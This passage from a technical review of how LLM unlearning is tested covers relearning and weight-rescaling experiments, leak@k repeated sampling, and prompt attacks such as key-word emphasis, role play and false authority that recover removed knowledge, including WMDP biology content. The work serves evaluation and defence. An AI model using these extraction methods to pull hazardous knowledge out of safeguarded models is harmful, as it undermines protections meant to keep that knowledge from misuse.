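| Filtering out related sciences as well | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

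Confining biology to reserved weights matched the strict filter while keeping the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. This confinement slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% or 6%. The model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could use the knowledge.

### Slow relearning with nothing missing

All three groups found that knowledge is harder to relearn after filtering than after unlearning. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues questioned whether slow relearning is evidence that information is missing.

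The argument relies on a property of attention. Each attention head has weights $W_Q$ that produce query vectors and weights $W_K$ that produce key vectors, and only the product of a query with a key affects the rest of the network. Multiplying $W_Q$ by a number $\alpha$ and dividing $W_K$ by $\alpha$ leaves that product unchanged, so the model gives exactly the same outputs and contains the same information.

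It doesn't learn in the same way, however. Let $g_Q$ be the gradient for the original query weights, which says how the error changes as they change. The rescaled weights are $\alpha$ times larger, so changing them by a given amount has only $1/\alpha$ of the effect, and their gradient is $g_Q/\alpha$. Converting the resulting step back to the original scale means dividing by $\alpha$ again. The same reasoning applies to the keys, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. With step size $\eta$, one step of ordinary gradient descent therefore changes the weights, on their original scale, by

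$$\Delta W_Q = -\frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\, g_Q \qquad\qquad \Delta W_K = -\eta\,\alpha^2\, g_K$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the query weights learn at a quarter of their former speed and the key weights at four times theirs, so two models that behave identically at the start will follow different paths. The formula doesn't determine which will recover first, because larger steps can speed up learning or overshoot.

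Rosati and colleagues tried this on O'Brien and colleagues' models. They trained each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, checking its accuracy every 25 steps, and repeated each experiment three times.

| Model | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
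| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though it had trained on all the hazardous documents and lost nothing. A different rescaling made the filtered model as fast as the original unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once scaling is taken into account.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. This attack was short and used exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps of scientific text. Accuracy on new questions was measured on only 100 items. The attack also used the full set of biology questions, on which O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. The filtered model scored 45.3%, so it may have learned to pick the longest option without learning any biology. A real attacker would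 look for the fastest rescaling of each model. Rosati and colleagues report only one rescaling of each, and the unfiltered model might also have a faster one.

The objection to using speed as evidence still holds, and it works in both directions. In one of Rosati and colleagues' examples, an input $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the right answer is $x$, and the model outputs $ax$ with $a = 0$. The output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. The error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, has a gradient of $-1$ at $a = 0$. A single gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right. It learns this in one step because its input is already in a useful form. Similarly, a filtered model that knows a lot of ordinary biology might learn the missing part quickly.

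Experiments on BERT-Tiny, a small language model, show the same disconnect. A version trained to recognise certain news topics and then made to unlearn them took about 252 steps to relearn the task, while a version never taught the task learned it in about 75. However, the version never taught the task was also much worse on the other topics. Rescaling cut the relearning time of one unlearned model from 280 steps to 25.

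Deeb and Roger's test is safer because it doesn't rely on speed. If training on $T$ restores $V$, the knowledge was in the weights, however they were scaled. Rescaling could only make the attack miss knowledge that is there. The Wikipedia experiment doesn't rely on speed either, so it is better evidence for filtering than the 10,000-step result.

### Could a model work out the missing science?

Even if a filter removes every statement of a fact, a model may be able to deduce the fact from the remaining text. If existing theory can't predict the result of an experiment, a model that has never seen the result can't deduce it, however long it reasons. But someone who understands a problem can, in principle, find an algorithm that solves it and check that it works. Filtering should therefore protect knowledge that can't be deduced much better than knowledge that can, though only experiments can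 show how much a given model would recover.

A direct test would need a model that had trained on filtered data and could reason well. The studies of filtered models described here don't provide this test. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training and answered in a single turn, Rathi and Radford's were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only text prediction. As a substitute, *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes unlearning a scientific result, along with everything that reveals it, and then testing whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms and tools.

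In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems that required a solution as fast as the unlearned algorithm. The models could run code, and a copy of the same unlearned model commented on failed attempts. For each algorithm, each model had 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint, and 128 with a step-by-step explanation.

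| Model | Algorithms recovered without hints | Successful attempts without hints | Successful attempts with step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 of 20 | 6.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 of 20 | 30.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 of 20 | 35.2% | 73.2% |

Nine of the algorithms were not recovered by any model without hints. The two models that reason at length found Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest routes in 55.5% and 88.3% of attempts, but never found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Almost all the successes were on the easier algorithms. Qwen's reasoning version did much better than its ordinary version of the same size, though the two also differ in training.

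The successes may not be rediscoveries, because unlearning rewarded the models for readable answers that didn't disclose the algorithm, and they could learn to give such answers without losing the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues accept this and treat the success rate as a rough upper bound on what the models could invent. The failures are hard to interpret too. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and only stopped the models from writing words in the algorithm's name, recovery still fell by 19–39%. A model can evidently fail at this task without having lost any knowledge, so an unlearned model's failure doesn't show that a filtered model would fail.

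The models used more computation and succeeded more often when they received comments on their mistakes. Without comments, they wrote less after each failed attempt and soon gave up. However, in the experiment that isolated the effect of the comments, they didn't help the models recover any more algorithms. The models also have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems could work out. Training a model without the algorithms would give a cleaner answer, but Zhao and colleagues considered it too expensive.

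## How should unlearning be tested when models compute at length?

A test that scores one greedy answer per question measures very little of what a model can do with a few thousand tokens, dozens of attempts and a search engine. But if a tester keeps adding computation until the right answer appears, some of the right answers will be lucky guesses, deductions or facts from outside the model. Both problems arise as soon as a tester samples a model more than once.

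### Counting leaks over many samples

If an unlearned model reveals a removed fact in 2% of its answers to a question, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. An average rate of 2% over a whole test can give a different result, because leak rates can vary between questions. If half the questions produce leaks 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, but only about 49% of the questions will produce a leak within 100 samples. A tester therefore needs many samples of each question.

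Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose a measure for this. Each answer gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and the measure is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

They draw $n = 200$ answers per question. If scores are either 0 or 1, and $c$ of the answers leak, the estimate is

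$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the 200 include a leak. With one leak in 200, the estimate for $k = 100$ is 50%.

On TOFU, a model with a billion parameters was made to forget 20 authors, and another model checked whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives leak@k as a percentage.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
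|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that balances forgetting and retention differently. PMC trains the model on those of its own answers that a second model selects. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds any that reveal the removed knowledge to the forget set.

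Questions differ in how easily they leak. With NPO, drawing 16 samples per question exposed 55.8% of the questions. If every question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6% per sample, the figure would have been 97.5%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The retrained reference suggests a milder conclusion, because it produced 62.2% of the answers within 128 samples without having trained on them. Some TOFU answers are easy to guess, especially in 128 attempts. NPO's excess over the reference is better evidence of residual knowledge. This excess grew from 3.7 points with one sample to 12.3 with 128, so repeated sampling revealed a gap that a single answer mostly missed. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the reference throughout.

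The retrained model used as the reference can also answer correctly. For example, one question from MUSE's news articles is about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly the 666 to Hel. The retrained model gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

Leakage also depends on the decoding settings. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, while top-$p$ sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. On TOFU, leakage grew with the number of samples when $p$ was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2, but hardly grew when $p$ was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. A low $p$ can exclude the unlikely first token of a forgotten answer, even though the model often produces the rest with high confidence once that token appears.

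A test that finds no leak can be misleading too. After NPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP stayed at 26% no matter how many samples the researchers drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when given no options it wrote gibberish. Even if a model works, finding no leak in 200 samples rules out only leak rates above 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1.5%, another 100 samples would contain at least one leak about 78% of the time.

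Other researchers have started to use the measure. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, steer a large model with two small ones, one trained on all the data ($p$) and one trained without the forget set ($q$). Writing $\ell$ for a model's logits, they replace the large model's logits $\ell_P$ with

$$\ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

The large model is then trained to imitate its steered version, so that it no longer needs the small models. On TOFU, the trained model matched the retrained reference on leak@k. The steered version was a good target to imitate because $q$ is itself a small retrained reference. By the classic standard, this result is better than RULE's 4.1%, even though the model leaks more.

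### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can recover more knowledge than drawing extra samples. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, removed words from each question one at a time to find which ones the original model relied on for its answer. They then asked the unlearned model the same question with an added line such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern."

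The comparison is with drawing several random samples from the same unlearned models. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this is how many of the forgotten answers came back:

| Test | Repeated sampling | Emphasising key words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

The researchers describe this as about twice as much, though the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2. The added line contains only question words and words already in the question, so it can hardly have taught the model the answer. But they gave the model several attempts at each question by trying different sets of words, and on a four-option test even a few attempts make a correct answer much more likely. Emphasising random words equally often would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones. An outside attacker would also have to guess the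 key words, because finding them requires the original model.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used a separate language model to write attack prompts for TOFU questions, with methods such as role play and false authority, and to rewrite those that failed. On ordinary questions, several of the unlearned models had scored above 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the retrained reference. Under attack, models trained with the four unlearning methods leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, compared with 87.5% for the original model.

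These figures need to be compared with those from a model retrained without the removed data and subjected to the same attack. Some prompts offered multiple-choice options or began the answer for the model. The researchers counted a response as a success if an automated judge scored it above 0.2 for leakage. They checked ten of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with seven. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 40% to 89%.

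### Two formal standards

Every test described so far tries particular prompts and settings. A formal definition of unlearning can cover all prompts and settings, but nobody can completely check whether a model meets it.

In the game described earlier, Brimhall and colleagues give the adversary a lot of information. It chooses the training data and the forget set, and receives the original model along with full descriptions of the training and unlearning procedures, before it has to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Their standard, computational unlearning, requires that for every efficient adversary,

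$$\Pr[\text{correct}] < \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a security parameter and the last term shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for any $c$. In the white-box version the adversary sees the weights, and in the black-box version it can only query the models.

In experiments with image classifiers, simple statistics identified the unlearned model more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images. One clue was excessive forgetting. Several unlearning methods made the deleted images less likely to be flagged as training data than they would be with a model that was never trained on them.

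Meeting this standard takes more than removing the knowledge. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning procedure can meet it for a network whose training involves randomness. An adversary can run the procedure on the original model and check whether the result exactly matches the model being tested. This works even if neither the unlearned model nor the model it is compared with contains any recoverable trace of the forget set.

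In practice, a tester can try only some methods of distinguishing the unlearned model from a retrained one, and if those fail, a better one might still work. The tester also needs the retrained model, which is usually too expensive to produce for a large language model.

Lin and colleagues, who built the AUBench benchmark for agents, define a worst-case recovery score that doesn't mention retraining:

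$$\text{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, $x$ is a question about the removed facts, $c$ is a condition such as having memory switched on, and $\alpha$ is a permitted strategy for prompting the agent and using its tools. $\tau$ is the full record of what the agent did, including searches and memory lookups, and $S_f$ measures how much of the removed knowledge appears anywhere in that record. The supremum is the least upper bound on this score over all conditions and permitted strategies. An agent passes if that bound is at most $\varepsilon_f$ and the agent's usefulness on other questions has fallen by at most $\varepsilon_r$.

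The definition averages each strategy's results over all questions and then takes the best strategy, whereas leak@k takes the answer that leaks most for each question and then averages. If one prompt recovers half the facts and another recovers the other half, each averages 50%, so the definition gives a score of 50%. If the permitted strategies include trying both prompts, the score is 100%. A tester who uses this score therefore has to say whether an attacker may combine prompts.

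Any actual test gives only a lower bound on the supremum, since an untried strategy might recover more. Lin and colleagues tested four conditions using greedy decoding and a word-overlap score, and they state that their results don't establish that information has been erased. The score also doesn't distinguish between the ways a model can reach an answer, so even a reference model retrained without the data could fail if it can look up or deduce the facts.

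### Recovering or teaching?

A stronger attack isn't always a better test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that testers sometimes give a model new information and then mistake what it has just learned for something it remembered.

One of their examples is a relearning attack on TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions about different authors. The model can't have remembered these authors, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. An unlearned model could improve in the same way even if it retained no knowledge of the authors.

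Optimised prompts raise a similar problem, because the prompt itself could in principle contain the answers. In one well-known attack, software optimised a single 100-token string to go before every question, which raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500.

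That calculation shows only that the string had enough capacity to hold the answers. The software adjusted the string using fewer than ten questions, so information about the other answers could only have come from the model or from patterns that the questions share.

In a more direct experiment, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, adjusted a string on that model using seven questions, and then gave the string to the ordinary version. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the memorised answers, or it may have led the model to use a trick such as choosing the longest option. Either way, a tester would have measured a 14-point "recovery" even though nobody had removed anything from the model.

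Teaching can't explain every recovery, though. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU had reduced accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set, too few to contain hundreds of answers, raised it to 62.4%.

They propose two principles. Minimal information injection means adding as little information as possible through prompts or training. Downstream task awareness means testing the model in the ways people will use it, because results in one format may not carry over to another. For example, the optimised string nearly restored the original accuracy when the software read off the most probable letter, but helped little when the model had to write out its answer.

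The first principle applies to repeated sampling too. When a scorer uses the answer key to pick the best of $k$ samples, the choice can supply up to $\log_2 k$ bits. For 128 samples that is 7 bits, more than the 4 needed to identify a birthplace among 16 cities. Taking the model's most common answer avoids this problem, because choosing it doesn't require the key.

Feng and colleagues also favour the adversarial compression ratio, which limits what the prompt can contribute. It divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. If 10 tokens make the model reproduce a 30-token passage, the ratio is 3, and much of the passage probably came from the model. Predictable text also compresses well, so the ratio should again be compared with that of a retrained reference.

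### Looking at the weights

A tester could also examine how unlearning changed the network. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how sensitive a model's predictions on a set of texts $C$ are to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction error. The CoFi score is the relative change in the whole list of sensitivities after unlearning. It has separate values for the forgotten subject, closely related material the model should keep, and general text.

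They then ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions with a larger CoFi change on the forgotten subject tended to recover more accuracy after relearning (rank correlation 0.65, $p = 0.030$).

Part of this pattern is almost automatic, because three of the methods had barely changed the model or lowered its accuracy, so relearning had nothing to restore. The pattern also fails at the other extreme. The method with the largest change on the forgotten subject, 14.2%, damaged the model so badly that relearning recovered almost nothing. Eleven versions of one model on one benchmark are too few to support predictions, and Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large change doesn't prove the removal will last.

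The change on general text is more immediately useful. Three of the attacked versions, including the one with the 14.2% change, had changed by 11% to 15% on general text and regained at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The relearning attack alone would make them look like the most durable of the methods that had reduced accuracy, but the models had collapsed. RMU's change on general text was only 0.2%, and it regained 27 points.

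### A testing protocol

In a thorough test, the developers would first state in writing whether they want to match the retrained reference or prevent a capability, since a model can match the reference and still have the capability. They should set the pass mark before they see any results.

Tests should also state what access an attacker has. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that makes a model answer "I don't know" when it starts on a forgotten subject. The paper reports that attacks on the weights and on the decoding changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1%. But as with REDaCT, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the detector, so the result doesn't show that the forgetting would survive a public release.

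The main experiment gives the original, unlearned and retrained models the same prompts and tools, and compares them at each budget of reasoning tokens, samples and tool calls. The original model shows whether a question is answerable, and the retrained model shows how well a model can do by guessing, deduction and lookup. The token budgets should include an empty reasoning trace, because forgotten answers sometimes return when reasoning is off. For an image generator, the equivalent test varies the sampler, the starting point and the number of denoising steps.

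Testers should repeat the runs under several decoding settings, including greedy decoding and sampling with $p = 1$. Picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates leakage, so testers can use half of the questions to find the most revealing settings and report results on the other half.

The software should log everything that enters from outside, including retrieved pages, stored memories, feedback on earlier answers and any examples used to tune a prompt. Testers can then separate the questions whose answers appear in the log from the rest. They should score reasoning traces and final answers separately, and check a sample of the automated verdicts by hand.

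To isolate residual knowledge, developers can train a model on facts that nobody could deduce, such as randomly assigned birthplaces for invented people, and then make it unlearn them. Asking about other invented people, who never appear in training, shows how often the model guesses correctly. Facts that follow from retained knowledge belong in a separate set, because correct answers about them could come from either re-derivation or residual knowledge.

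Finally, the results should be curves showing accuracy at each budget, with uncertainty intervals. Those intervals need to cover several unlearning runs because a different random seed can reverse a result, as the experiment with swapped reasoning traces showed.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers train a model on the birthplaces of 200 fictional authors, each drawn at random from 16 cities, and then try to remove this knowledge through unlearning. Nothing else in the training data hints at an author's city. For the last row, the agent's search tool has a page naming the city for exactly half the authors.

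| Budget (invented data) | Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Unlearned minus retrained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 96% | 7% | 6% | 1 point (−4 to 6) |
| One answer after 2,000 reasoning tokens | 97% | 15% | 6% | 9 points (3 to 15) |
| Most common of 50 such answers | 98% | 24% | 7% | 17 points (10 to 24) |
| Most common of 50, with search | 99% | 61% | 54% | 7 points (−3 to 17) |

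The second and third rows show residual knowledge that takes more computation to reach. A tester who stopped at the first row would miss it and report successful unlearning. The retrained model stays close to the 6.25% guessing rate however much computation it uses, so guessing and deduction can't explain the difference.

With search, the unlearned model's accuracy jumps to 61%, but this overstates the failure of unlearning because most of the increase comes from the search pages. The overall comparison with the retrained reference model also becomes inconclusive. We can use the record of retrieved text to separate the authors with a page from those without one. For the 100 authors with a page, the unlearned model gets 99 right and the retrained model gets 100. For the 100 without one, the unlearned model gets 23 right and the retrained model gets 8. That 15-point difference has an interval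 of 5 to 25, so the residual knowledge is visible again.

Now suppose the developers add another 200 authors, for whom the retained facts narrow the birthplace down to two cities:

| Budget (invented data) | Unlearned | Retrained | Unlearned minus retrained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 9% | 8% | 1 point (−4 to 6) |
| One answer after 2,000 reasoning tokens | 54% | 48% | 6 points (−4 to 16) |
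| Most common of 50 such answers | 59% | 50% | 9 points (−1 to 19) |

The unlearned model rises from 9% to 54%, but the retrained model does nearly the same, so the rise alone doesn't show that reasoning undid the unlearning. The same amount of residual knowledge is also harder to detect here, because both models are already right about half the time. This second set therefore gives no clear evidence of failure if the aim was to undo the influence of particular records, though both models fail if the aim was to stop anyone from learning the birthplaces.

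The intervals cover only the choice of questions for a single unlearning run, and another seed might give a quite different curve.

### The cost of a proper test

The 50-sample runs without search account for most of the computation in this example. Three models each answer 400 questions 50 times, at 2,000 tokens per answer, for a total of 120 million tokens. A network needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it produces. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, the runs therefore take about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

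Training uses about six operations per parameter per token, so retraining one such model as a reference on 550 billion tokens takes about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, nearly 14,000 times as many as generating the long answers. For the largest models, Merchant and Levy estimate that a single training run takes millions of hours of processor time.

Planted facts avoid much of this problem. The rate at which a model would guess them correctly is known in advance and can be checked in the same model by asking about the people who never appeared in training, so measuring residual knowledge of these facts doesn't require retraining. However, a few hundred invented birthplaces may be easier to remove than a subject that appears in millions of documents.

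For real subjects, developers could save a copy of the model partway through training and introduce the sensitive material only after that point. They could then produce a reference by repeating only the last part of training without that material. However, Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts taught in a late extra round can be easier to unlearn than older ones, which would make the test too lenient. A small retrained model could also stand in for the reference, but a large model may deduce things that a small one can't.

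Testers can reduce sampling by starting with a few answers per question and drawing more only where none has leaked the removed knowledge, as long as they set the stopping rule in advance. CoFi requires no long answers, so it could help them decide which unlearned models to examine first. The work of checking verdicts by hand is harder to reduce. If the true rate of agreement is about 70%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes more than 300 checks, and for a subject like biosecurity, experts have to do them.
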